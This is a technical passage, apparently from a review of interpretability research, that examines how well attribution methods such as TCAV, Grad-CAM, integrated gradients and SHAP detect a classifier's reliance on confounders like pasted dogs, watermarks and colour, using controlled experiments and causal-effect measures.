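Yang and Kim ran a second experiment to cover the range between the extremes of the object and scene classifiers. It uses only scene labels and varies the fraction of scene classes that contain a dog, which they call the dog's commonality, k. At k = 0.1, every bamboo forest has a dog and no other scene does. At k = 0.2, a second class also has dogs, and at k = 1 all ten classes do. The dog is a confounder up to k = 0.9 because it is associated with the label, but at k = 1 it is only a common feature. Yang and Kim trained one ResNet-50 for each of the ten values of k, again starting from ImageNet weights.

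The classes without dogs contain no pasted objects, according to the documentation that Yang and Kim released with their software. A network can therefore do as well by detecting any pasted object, for instance from its sharp outline, as by recognising a dog. If the other scenes had contained backpacks and birds, the network would have had to tell those apart from dogs. So the experiment measures the importance of a pasted object that happens to be a dog, and the results might differ for a dog that was in the original photograph.

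### How much information the dog carries

The ten classes are equally large and a fraction k of them contain dogs, so the chance that a picture with a dog shows a bamboo forest is 1/(10k). That is 1 at k = 0.1 and 0.2 at k = 0.5. At k = 1 it is 0.1, the same as for a picture chosen at random. Yang and Kim conclude that the dog is more important when fewer classes contain it, and that a good attribution method should then give it a higher attribution.

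This is true for bamboo forests but not for the label as a whole. Information theory measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Naming one of ten equally common scenes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. Because the scene determines whether there is a dog, the information that the dog carries about the scene equals the binary entropy of k:

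H(k) = −k log₂ k − (1 − k) log₂(1 − k).

This is 0.47 bits at k = 0.1, rises to 1 bit at k = 0.5, then falls to 0.47 bits at k = 0.9 and 0 at k = 1. The dog is as informative at 0.9 as at 0.1 because, when nine classes have dogs, a picture without one must belong to the tenth.

For the narrower question of whether a picture is a bamboo forest, the dog's information is

H(0.1) − k × H(1/(10k)).

The first term is the uncertainty before looking for a dog, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Pictures without a dog add nothing to the second term, because bamboo forests always have a dog and so these pictures cannot be bamboo forests. The difference between the terms falls as k rises, from 0.47 bits at k = 0.1 to 0.11 at k = 0.5 and 0.02 at k = 0.9.

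A network trained at k = 0.9 could thus rely heavily on whether a dog is present to recognise the one scene without dogs, and a test on bamboo forests might not reveal this. Pasting a dog into pictures of the dog-free scene would be a better test.

### The accuracy drops

To check that the dog's importance decreased, Yang and Kim measured each network's accuracy on bamboo forests with and without the dog. The table shows five of the ten networks and the information the dog carried in their training data.

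| k | Bits about "bamboo forest or not" | Bits about the whole label | Accuracy with dog | Accuracy without dog | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 97% | 78% | 19 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 98% | 77% | 21 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.97 | 95% | 81% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 92% | 93% | −1 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 95% | 93% | 2 |

The drop was between 14 and 21 points in all six networks up to k = 0.6, and about zero in the four from k = 0.7 onwards. So the dog mattered less at high k, but the change looks more abrupt than gradual. Each accuracy was measured on only about 100 pictures, so a figure near 78% has a sampling error of about 4 points. The differences among the first six networks could easily be noise, but noise is a much less likely explanation for the gap between those six and the other four.

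Nothing in the training data changes abruptly between k = 0.6 and k = 0.7. The dog gives nearly the same amount of information about the whole label at both values. By k = 0.6, the information it gives about bamboo forests has already fallen by more than four fifths, but removing the dog still lowers accuracy by 14 points.

For every k below 1, every bamboo forest in the training data has a dog. A network that fully exploited this would rule out bamboo forest whenever there was no dog, and so would misclassify every dog-free bamboo forest, at k = 0.9 as much as at k = 0.1. The actual networks gave far more weight to the scene. At k = 0.1, detecting the dog would have been enough to classify every bamboo forest correctly, yet the network missed 3% of those with a dog and recognised 78% of those without. The networks that Kim and colleagues trained on captioned cabs behaved similarly.

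Unfamiliarity with bamboo forests without dogs probably did not cause the drops. None of the ten networks was trained on such pictures, but four of them classified these about as well as the ones with dogs. The training data for the network at k = 1 included no scenes of any kind without a dog, and that network lost only about 2 points.

The step may instead reflect the order in which the classes received dogs. For example, a network might tend to confuse bamboo forests with corn fields. As long as corn fields have no dogs, the network can use the dog to tell the two scenes apart, and removing it makes the network mistake some bamboo forests for corn fields. Once corn fields have dogs too, the network has to learn to distinguish the scenes by their plants, and removing the dog does little harm. The drop would then disappear at the value of k where corn fields receive dogs. This is a guess,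 but it would be easy to test by adding dogs to the classes in a different order, or by checking which scenes the misclassified pictures were mistaken for. Training several networks at each k would also help, since some of the pattern could be due to chance with only one.

Accuracy is also too coarse to show small effects, so the networks with k of 0.7 or more may still rely on the dog a little. Measuring the fall in confidence for each picture would show whether they do.

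### What the correlations can show

For each attribution method, Yang and Kim calculated the model contrast score between each network and the one trained at k = 1. This score measures how much more attribution the dog received when it was less common. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these scores and the accuracy drops. A correlation of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line.

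TCAV had the highest correlation, with Grad-CAM close behind. The scores of the other methods changed much less, and those of guided backpropagation hardly changed.

Since the accuracy drops fall into two groups, a method can achieve a high correlation without measuring importance finely. A method that gave one score to the six networks up to k = 0.6 and a lower score to the other four would have a correlation of about 0.97. A score that decreased linearly with k would reach about 0.87, and one can compute it without examining the networks. A correlation of about 0.8 would therefore be weak evidence in a method's favour. A correlation close to 1 would show that the method separates the two groups, but not that it can detect intermediate degrees of importance, because the accuracy drops include almost none.

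The correlation also ignores the size of the changes. If one method's contrast score fell from 0.5 to 0 and another's from 0.002 to 0, both between k = 0.6 and k = 0.7, they would have the same correlation with the drops. A person looking at the second method's heat maps would see no difference between the networks. Yang and Kim's observation that most methods changed very little is therefore at least as useful as the correlations.

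The released software includes 200 pictures of dogs in bedrooms for this comparison, but the published accuracy drops are for bamboo forests. In a network trained without dogs in bedrooms, the dog would be evidence against the correct label. Anyone repeating the experiment should compare attributions for the bedroom pictures with accuracy drops for the same pictures.

### Why a step may suit TCAV

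TCAV's score tends to jump between extremes, which could help it match a step. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on new object and scene classifiers trained on the BAM pictures. They reasoned that a concept irrelevant to a network should score about 0.5, since moving along its concept activation vector should raise a class's output about as often as it lowers it. But irrelevant concepts typically scored close to 0 or 1.

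TCAV ignores the size of each derivative, so a tiny positive effect in every picture is enough for a score of 1. Schrouff and colleagues found a similar problem in a small network that identified whether a bar was horizontal or vertical with 100% test accuracy. The bars were red or green, and the colour was unrelated to the label, but TCAV still showed a significant effect of colour in two of the network's three layers.

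The same behaviour could also have ruined TCAV's correlation if the score had been 0 in some of the four networks that hardly relied on the dog and 1 in others. TCAV still ranked first, which suggests that this did not happen much, perhaps because Yang and Kim averaged the score over several layers. But the result depends on four networks and one concept, so it is not strong evidence that TCAV can be trusted to recognise an unimportant concept.

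Schrouff and colleagues proposed a replacement, integrated conceptual sensitivity, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to concepts. It adds up the gradients between a baseline and the picture's activations in one layer, counting only the part that lies along the concept activation vector. One of their baselines is the picture's own activations, a, minus a fixed amount λ of the concept activation vector v. With that baseline, the score for a class reduces to

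h(a) − h(a − λv),

where h is the network's output for that class. This is a removal test carried out inside the network, and unlike the TCAV score it measures the size of an effect. Irrelevant concepts consistently scored close to 0. The method did worse in large networks when there were few example pictures of the concept, with some scores falling below 0.1%. Adding flipped and recoloured copies of the examples improved the results in most layers. The ten dog networks would be a good further test, particularly if the experimenter also measured how much the output changed when the dog was removed from the picture.

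Yang and Kim could apply all of these methods to the dog because they had pasted it in themselves and knew it was there. People who examine a network in practice often don't know which misleading concept to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using networks that verifiably relied on artefacts placed in their training data. They tested attribution methods, concept methods and methods that rank the training examples by their influence on a prediction. They concluded that such methods may be ineffective when the user doesn't already know about the spurious correlation, which is less encouraging than TCAV's and Grad-CAM's results on the dog.

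## Watermarks that predict the label, watermarks that do not, and watermarks never seen in training

In a prominent success for attribution methods, researchers in 2019 applied layer-wise relevance propagation to a network that distinguished horses from cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned to use it. But such a map is weak evidence if the method would also have highlighted a watermark that the network ignored. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this possibility by varying only the watermark's role in training.

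### Three versions of the same photographs

Clark and colleagues made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark (a logo with some text) near the top. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats have it. In the third version, no picture has a watermark. For each version, they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points per split. Chance differences between training runs are therefore much less of a concern than in Yang and Kim's experiments.

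They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a network gives a random dog image a higher dog score than a random cat image, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
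| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

In the first row, the confounded networks' score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the mark stopped predicting the label, so they relied on the mark. They also used the animals, because a network that used only the mark would score 0.80 on the confounded pictures, below their 0.92. Such a network would rank 64% of dog-cat pairs correctly and another 32% at random.

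On pictures without watermarks, the confounded networks had an AUROC of 0.863. AUROC depends only on how a network ranks the pictures, so it would not change if the missing watermark lowered every picture's dog score by the same amount. The balanced networks' higher AUROC of 0.892 therefore suggests that the confounded networks had learned slightly less about cats and dogs.

In the last row, networks that had never seen the watermark did worse when it appeared, and worst when it appeared mostly on dogs, probably because the mark lowered their dog scores. The spread between networks in that worst case was about 3 points, but the same pattern appeared when the mark's position varied. A concept absent from training can therefore still affect the output.

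### Suppressors and the statistical association property

In the balanced version, the watermark carries no information about the animal, but a network may still benefit from detecting it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a minimal example of such a suppressor. Let z be the signal that determines the label and η a disturbance unrelated to it. The model receives two inputs:

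x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η.

The second input is useless on its own, but subtracting it from the first recovers the signal exactly (x₁ − x₂ = z). If the signal is 1 and the disturbance is 3, the inputs are 4 and 3, and their difference is 1. The gradient of this model is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so a map of absolute gradients would show both inputs as equally important.

A translucent watermark can act as x₂. Clark and colleagues' watermark changes a pixel of brightness x to 1 − w(1 − x), where w is between 0.2 and 0.4 within the logo and text. At w = 0.2, dark fur with a brightness of 0.1 becomes 0.82, which is brighter than most white fur in shadow. A network that recognises the logo can allow for this brightening.

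*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. An attribution method that follows this rule has the statistical association property. Methods that credit suppressors, which are features that only help to cancel noise, lack this property. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that these methods cannot answer questions about confounding because they do not separate suppressors from features associated with the target.

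This requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to learn about the data, but less so for someone who wants to know what the model relies on. In the example above, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1, so the model relies on x₂, and a method that assigned x₂ zero importance would be wrong about the model. The distinction affects whether a network needs correcting. A network that relies on a confounder may fail on new data, but Clark and colleagues' balanced networks did equally well with and without watermarks, so correcting them would have been unnecessary and might have made them worse.

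### Five hypotheses about the maps

To measure how much attribution the mark received, Clark and colleagues defined the relative importance of the watermark (RIW). If aᵢ is the attribution of pixel i, W the set of pixels in the mark and D the number of pixels in the picture, then

RIW = [Σ |aᵢ| over W ÷ |W|] ÷ [Σ |aᵢ| over the whole picture ÷ D].

An RIW of 1 means the mark's pixels get as much attribution, on average, as the picture's pixels overall, and 2 means twice as much. The mark covers 1,983 of the picture's 16,384 pixels, or about 12%, so an RIW of 2 corresponds to 24% of the total attribution, and the highest possible value is about 8.3. Clark and colleagues computed the RIW for every test picture with and without the mark, using the same pixels each time.

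They considered four explanations for a high RIW.

| Hypothesis | Expected RIW |
|---|---|
| Informativeness | Highest in the confounded networks, and similar with and without the mark |
| Suppression | Much higher in the balanced networks than in those trained without watermarks |
| Novelty | High only when the mark appears to networks that never saw it |
| Salience | High in all networks whenever the mark is visible |

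Salience here means how much something stands out in the picture, for example through brightness or sharp edges. The first hypothesis predicts similar values with and without the mark. The mark always appears in the same place, so an empty spot suggests a cat as strongly as a mark suggests a dog. A fifth hypothesis was that none of the four explains the results, or that several do together. Only the first two hypotheses would mean that the maps reflect what a network has learned.

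The experiment covered five attribution methods: integrated gradients, two variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deconvolution and gradient SHAP. LRP-ε adds a small constant to keep its divisions stable, and LRP-αβ weights positive and negative contributions differently. Deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, passes only positive signals backwards. Gradient SHAP averages gradients between the picture and one or more baselines to approximate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit among players. For comparison, Clark and colleagues also used an edge-detection filter and the raw picture as attribution maps, although neither involves a network.

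The table gives the average RIW for dog pictures. The last column gives the range across the three kinds of network when the same pictures had no watermark.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks | Mark absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.01–1.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 | 1.04–1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 | 1.04–1.19 |
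| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 | 1.06–1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 | 0.97–1.15 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.05 |
| Raw picture | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

Across all three kinds of network, the presence of the mark explained 45% (deconvolution) to 67% (LRP-ε) of the variance in RIW. Whether the network was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that salience is the main cause of high attribution and that what the network has learned matters little. They add that earlier successes may need re-examination, because the features researchers hoped to find were often also the most conspicuous.

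The figure of 2% to 3% makes the methods look worse than they are. All five gave the mark more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, and the differences were statistically significant. All five would rank the two kinds of network correctly under Yang and Kim's model contrast score, in which salience cancels out. The percentage is small partly because Clark and colleagues pooled pictures with and without the mark, so the large effect of the mark's presence adds to the total variance. Their published means and standard errors imply that, among marked pictures alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains about a tenth of the variance for integrated gradients and a fifth for LRP-αβ.

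The two factors also varied by different amounts. The mark went from absent to plainly visible, but the share of dogs with a mark rose only from 50% to 80%. Training with the mark on every dog and no cat would probably have had a larger effect.

These points don't help a user who has only one network and no others to compare it with. An RIW of 1.8 could easily come from a confounded or a balanced network, and the highest values came from networks trained without the mark. Those high values may be partly correct attribution, since the unseen mark did affect the networks' performance. Clark and colleagues say they can't completely dismiss the informativeness and novelty hypotheses.

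### Inverting the colour encoding

Watermarks are both bright and sharp-edged, so either property could explain the attribution they receive. To separate the two, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, where 1 was darkest and 0 brightest, which kept the information in the pictures the same. The retrained networks performed almost the same as the originals. The confounded ones scored 0.922 on confounded pictures and 0.782 on balanced ones.

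The attributions changed a great deal. In all three kinds of network, gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the marked area less attribution when the mark was present than when it was absent. Integrated gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced networks but showed no visible shift in the third kind. Deconvolution, LRP-αβ and the edge filter still gave the area more when the mark was present. So the first three methods mostly followed the pixel values, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ seem to have responded more to edges.

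Much of this happens because integrated gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from the baseline, which is zero here. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.2 to 0.84. Under the usual encoding, zero means black, so the multiplier becomes about four times as large. Under the inverted encoding, zero means white, so the same brightening takes the pixel from 0.8 to 0.16 and the multiplier shrinks to a fifth. A network could therefore rely on the watermark equally under both encodings and still produce opposite maps.

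A much smaller error in the baseline can also make integrated gradients fail. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. The network counts the pixels of each foreground colour and outputs the most common colour. Integrated gradients passed their test when the baseline was the true background, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each channel), but failed when it was black, the default in many applications.

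A better baseline for the watermark would be the same picture without the mark. The attributions would then add up to the change in score that the mark causes, which is the classifier's reliance on it. This only works if the researcher already suspects the mark and can remove it, and in that case the removal test gives the same answer without a map. Clark and colleagues deliberately used default settings, reasoning that users can't tune a method to find something they don't know about.

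### Brightness as the confounder

Their second experiment used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, encoded by hue, lightness and saturation instead of red, green and blue. In the confounded version, they darkened half the animal pictures and brightened half the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the baseline version, every picture had the same distribution of lightness.

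The confounded networks relied on lightness far more than the earlier ones had relied on the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.968 on confounded pictures to 0.643 on balanced ones. The AUROC of the balanced and baseline networks stayed between 0.875 and 0.898 on all three test sets.

Clark and colleagues then measured how much attribution the lightness channel received relative to the average of the three channels. In the confounded networks, dark pictures should have scored as high as bright ones, because darkness was as good a sign of an animal as brightness was of a vehicle. Only deconvolution showed this pattern. Its scores rose for both kinds of picture in the confounded networks and did not change noticeably in the others. With the other methods, brightened pictures scored higher than unaltered ones and darkened pictures lower, whichever version the network had trained on. The gap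 between dark and bright pictures was somewhat wider in the confounded networks, especially for LRP-αβ, so these methods weren't completely insensitive to training.

Given only the watermark experiment, one could object that the networks relied on the mark too weakly for it to show up in the maps. The lightness experiment makes this objection much less convincing, at least for these methods.

### Methods and measurements that Clark and colleagues left out

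They did not try Grad-CAM or concept methods, although Grad-CAM and TCAV had responded best to differences between networks in Yang and Kim's benchmark. They also did not test the plain gradient, or any network other than a small convolutional one. Their conclusion about "feature attribution" therefore covers only five methods, three of which depend directly on a zero baseline or on the size of the pixel values.

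There is some evidence that Grad-CAM is better. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, trained networks to recognise blond hair in 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 25 of the blond people were women, and all but 25 of the others were men. They ranked the regions of the picture by Grad-CAM attribution and correlated this ranking with that of a network trained to predict gender, after adjusting for the ranking of a hair network trained on roughly balanced data. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50. It fell as they added exceptions to the training data, and eventually became negative. So the Grad-CAM maps reflected how strongly hair colour and gender were linked in training.

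A probe on the same networks was much less informative. It detected gender with an AUROC of 0.982 in the most biased network and 0.972 in the balanced one, a difference too small to show which network relied on gender.

Grad-CAM gives mixed results when the confounder is missing from the picture. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, trains a network to associate a white square in the corner with cars. On pictures with the square, the highest value falls on the corner in 100% of cases for Grad-CAM and 96% for the gradient. On pictures without the square, it still falls there in 92% of cases for Grad-CAM and 56% for the gradient. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), however, a network learned to recognise sheep by a coloured patch and then classified a sheep without the patch as a cow, and Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. The difference may be because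 the square had a fixed place where the network could detect its absence, but the second result comes from a single picture.

Another limitation is that RIW uses absolute values, so a mark can score highly even if the effects of its parts cancel out. This may happen in a balanced network that has learned to cancel the mark's influence. Accurate signed values would reveal the cancellation, but their accuracy is not guaranteed. In Zhang and colleagues' hand-built network, the DeepSHAP method found the relevant pixels but often failed to show whether they counted for or against the class.

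Averaging over the marked area may also discard useful information. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 networks to rely on a planted artefact and 100 on clean pictures, then trained another classifier to guess from a single map which group a network belonged to. The artefacts were a square, a stripe and noise over the whole picture. On integrated gradients maps from networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time for flat shapes and at least 98% for rendered 3D shapes. It was right only 57% to 74% of the time when it used the output of a method that extracts named concepts from the activations. The classifier often succeeded even with maps of pictures without the artefact, which showed nothing a person would notice.

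This is more encouraging than Adebayo and colleagues' results with unknown spurious correlations, but it doesn't contradict the watermark study. The clean networks were trained without the artefact, so the task resembles distinguishing confounded networks from those trained without watermarks, where Clark and colleagues also found larger differences. Distinguishing confounded networks from balanced ones may be harder. The classifier also needs many example networks known to rely on the same artefact, which an auditor who doesn't know what to look for won't have.

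### Making the planted feature necessary

In the cat and dog experiment, the network could always use the animal instead of the mark. A network may completely ignore a planted feature, even one that predicts the label perfectly. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a training set of two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The trained network classified both correctly, and still did when it was shown only the shapes at the edges. When it was shown only the central shapes, it was right half the time, no better than guessing. Because the training set was so small, the example proves only that this can happen, not that it is common.

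Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, had already proposed a way to prevent it. They make the original content of the pictures less informative by reassigning the labels at random, then add a new feature that depends on the reassigned label. With two classes, each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise. The expected accuracy of a network that ignores the new feature can't exceed

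max(r, 1 − r).

Suppose r = 0.5 and the pictures show two similar species of tern. A coin toss decides whether each picture counts as positive or negative, so the bird does not predict the label. The experimenter then puts a watermark on every positive picture and on no negative one. A network that uses only the birds will average 50% accuracy. Its chance of getting at least 190 of 200 test pictures right is less than 1 in 10⁴³, so a network with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark. At r = 0.8, a network that ignores the watermark is limited to 80% accuracy, so one with 95% accuracy must be using the watermark for at least some pictures.

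The guarantee applies to the whole area where a watermark can appear, not to particular pixels within it, because the absence of a watermark is also informative. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure the share of total attribution that falls inside this area. At r = 0.5, the share should be close to 100%.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with one of five planted features: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. They tested five attribution methods on these networks: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, gradient SHAP and LIME, which hides patches of a picture and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output. None consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution inside the area of the planted feature. Gradient SHAP did best, averaging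 69% inside areas that covered 40% of the picture, which is a relative importance of about 1.7 out of a possible 2.5. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the planted features were, for example by changing the watermark's font size. More visible features consistently received more attribution only for SHAP with watermarks. If salience were the main cause of attribution everywhere, this should have happened in the other cases too. Salience therefore seems less dominant here than in Clark and colleagues' results, although a larger font is not the same as a brighter mark.

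In another experiment, r varied from 0.5 to 1. As r rises, the birds become more informative, so a network can rely less on the planted feature. For a network with perfect accuracy, the planted feature's share of the credit under Shapley values is at least 1.5 − r, which is 100% at r = 0.5 and 70% at r = 0.8. As expected, SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose. The gradient's attribution also followed the expected range, but only for pictures with the watermark. The other planted features showed no such trend, even with SHAP.

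So at least one attribution method can track a change in reliance on a watermark, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Clark and colleagues' conclusion. The choice of baseline may help explain the disagreement. Both groups used gradient SHAP, but Zhou and colleagues used all the test pictures as baselines, while Clark and colleagues used zero. With other photographs as baselines, bright pixels receive less attribution merely for being bright.

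Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any audit, developers train a network that must use a known feature and check that their method finds it. The watermark study suggests also training a second network on data where that feature is unrelated to the label, because a method that highlights any conspicuous feature would pass the first check.

### The same test with text

Label reassignment also works for sentences. Zhou and colleagues gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The articles were then the only words that could predict the label.

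They first tested attention, the weights that a network gives to words when it combines them into a representation of the text, which researchers sometimes read as attributions. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, but they received only 8.6% of the attention, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. In a variation, only the articles in the first half of each review depended on the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points, so networks that solved the task equally well differed greatly in their attention weights.

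Rationale models did much better. They have a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that receives only those, so the prediction can't depend on anything else. In the first experiment, most of them selected articles almost perfectly. In the variation, they still selected almost only articles, but some missed informative articles and included uninformative ones from the other half of the review. These errors were more common in the version trained by reinforcement learning. The selected words always contained enough information for the prediction, but a reader could not tell which of them the classifier had used.

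## Measuring a confounder's effect by adding and removing it

Goyal and colleagues measured a classifier's reliance on a concept without attribution maps. They changed only that concept in a picture and recorded how much the classifier's output changed. They then compared the results with TCAV scores. TCAV had ranked first in Yang and Kim's benchmark, but in these experiments it gave high scores to confounders that the networks used little or not at all.

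### Causal effect and conditional difference

Their measure, the causal concept effect, is the formula for reliance given earlier: the average output when an experimenter adds the concept, minus the average when the experimenter removes it. Without the do-operators, the formula gives the conditional difference, which leaves the pictures as they are and compares those that have the concept with those that don't:

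E[f(I) | C = 1] − E[f(I) | C = 0].

The conditional difference can be computed without editing any inputs, but it includes the effect of everything that tends to accompany the concept. Suppose a classifier has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. Both are equally common, but 60% of the horizontal bars and only 40% of the vertical ones are red, and the rest are green. A perfect classifier that ignores colour gives red bars an average "horizontal" score of 0.6 and green bars 0.4. The conditional difference is therefore 0.2, although the causal effect of colour is 0.

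Statisticians often adjust for other variables to deal with confounding. Goyal and colleagues doubt this would work for photographs, because nobody can list everything that links a concept to the rest of the picture. Holding the pixels fixed doesn't help either, since a concept affects the classifier only through them. For the same reason, anyone who can edit the picture can measure the effect without knowing how the classifier works.

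The measured effect depends on the kind of edit. The ideal edit for measuring how much a "doctor" classifier relies on gender would replace each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Pasting a fixed picture of a car into a street scene is much easier, but it measures only the effect of that car in that place.

Goyal and colleagues could calculate the true effect for pictures they had constructed themselves, because they could edit those directly. For other pictures, they trained a generative model called a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder turns such a list, a class label and a value for the concept into a picture. For one estimate, they used only the decoder. They drew random numbers, generated one picture with the concept and one without, and compared the classifier's outputs. For the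 other, they encoded a real picture, decoded it with the concept reversed, and compared the classifier's outputs for the decoded picture and the original. This second method also works for a chosen set of pictures, such as those the classifier gets wrong.

The generative model learns from the same confounded data as the classifier, so it might draw a car whenever it draws a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues expected the model to reduce confounding but not remove it completely.

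### Coloured bars

The simplest experiment uses pictures of a single red or green bar. A small network predicts whether the bar is horizontal or vertical, and colour is the confounder. The table shows the effect of red on the "horizontal" score, which can be at most 1.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
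| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even at 99/1, the network used orientation as well as colour, since changing a bar from green to red raised the "horizontal" score by 0.58 on average.

The conditional difference gives almost no information about these networks. Given the percentages in the first column, an error-free classifier that ignored colour would have values of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98, all within 0.05 of the measured ones.

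Goyal and colleagues also describe two cases that are not in the table. When both colours were equally common in each class, the network ignored colour, and TCAV correctly rated it as unimportant, although Schrouff and colleagues later found significant TCAV scores for colour in a similar network. The clearest evidence against TCAV in Goyal and colleagues' paper is the second case, in which 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red. Given enough training data, the network still ignored colour. It made the same prediction for a bar in either colour, so colour had no effect, but the TCAV score was 1.0, the maximum.

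### Bathrooms and showers

The next experiment used Yang and Kim's method of pasting objects into scenes. A ResNet-50, which could already recognise 365 kinds of scene, learned to distinguish bathrooms from showers. Some pictures had the same object pasted in at a fixed size and position.

Goyal and colleagues chose bathrooms and showers because they are easy to confuse. When they used scenes that were easier to tell apart, the networks learned to ignore the object, and its effect was zero. This result fits one possible explanation for the sudden change in Yang and Kim's dog experiment, which is that a network uses the dog only to separate scenes it would otherwise confuse. It also means the correlation between a concept and a label is a poor guide to how much a network relies on the concept, unless one knows how hard the task is without it.

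| Object present in bathrooms / showers | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | Conditional difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The decoder-only estimates are close to the true effects in both experiments. The estimates that start from a real picture are often only about half as large, and for bars at 99/50 they miss nearly the whole effect. Goyal and colleagues don't explain why, but the encoder's numbers may already contain the colour or the object, so that reversing the concept changes the picture too little.

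TCAV ranks the four bathroom networks in the right order, but so does the conditional difference. Across all four, reliance was greater when the correlation in the data was stronger, so a method could get the order right by measuring only the correlation.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities' faces. The network predicted gender, and the confounder was blond hair. They couldn't edit the hair by hand, so they used another generative model, StarGAN, as the reference. When 60% of the women and 40% of the men were blond, the effect was about 0.05 and the TCAV score was 0.76. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, the effect was 0.52 and the TCAV score was 1.00. In that second case, their own model gave estimates close to StarGAN's, 0.59 from the decoder alone and 0.51 from real pictures. This agreement is weaker evidence than the bar results,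 because both generators might change something else along with the hair.

At a 60/40 split, TCAV gave nearly the same score in all three experiments (0.76, 0.72 and 0.76), although the effects differed (0.00, 0.13 and about 0.05) and the experiment with the largest effect had the lowest score.

### A target, a confounder and an irrelevant mark

Goyal and colleagues proposed two tests to check their generative model. The first measures the effect of the label itself, which should be large for any accurate classifier. The second measures the effect of a dummy mark that appears at random in half the pictures of every class, which should be almost zero. They ran both tests on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own typical colour. The results let readers compare a target, a confounder and an irrelevant concept on one scale.

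With ten digits, Goyal and colleagues averaged the absolute change in probability over all ten classes, so the largest possible effect is 0.2. This happens when, for example, changing a 3 to an 8 moves all of the probability from one class to the other. Two classes change by 1 and the other eight don't change, so the average is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2.

| Concept | Role | Effect | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
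| Digit | Target | 0.152 | 76% |
| Colour, least variation within each digit | Confounder | 0.094 | 47% |
| Colour, most variation within each digit | Confounder | 0.058 | 29% |
| Random mark | Irrelevant | 0.003 | 1.5% |

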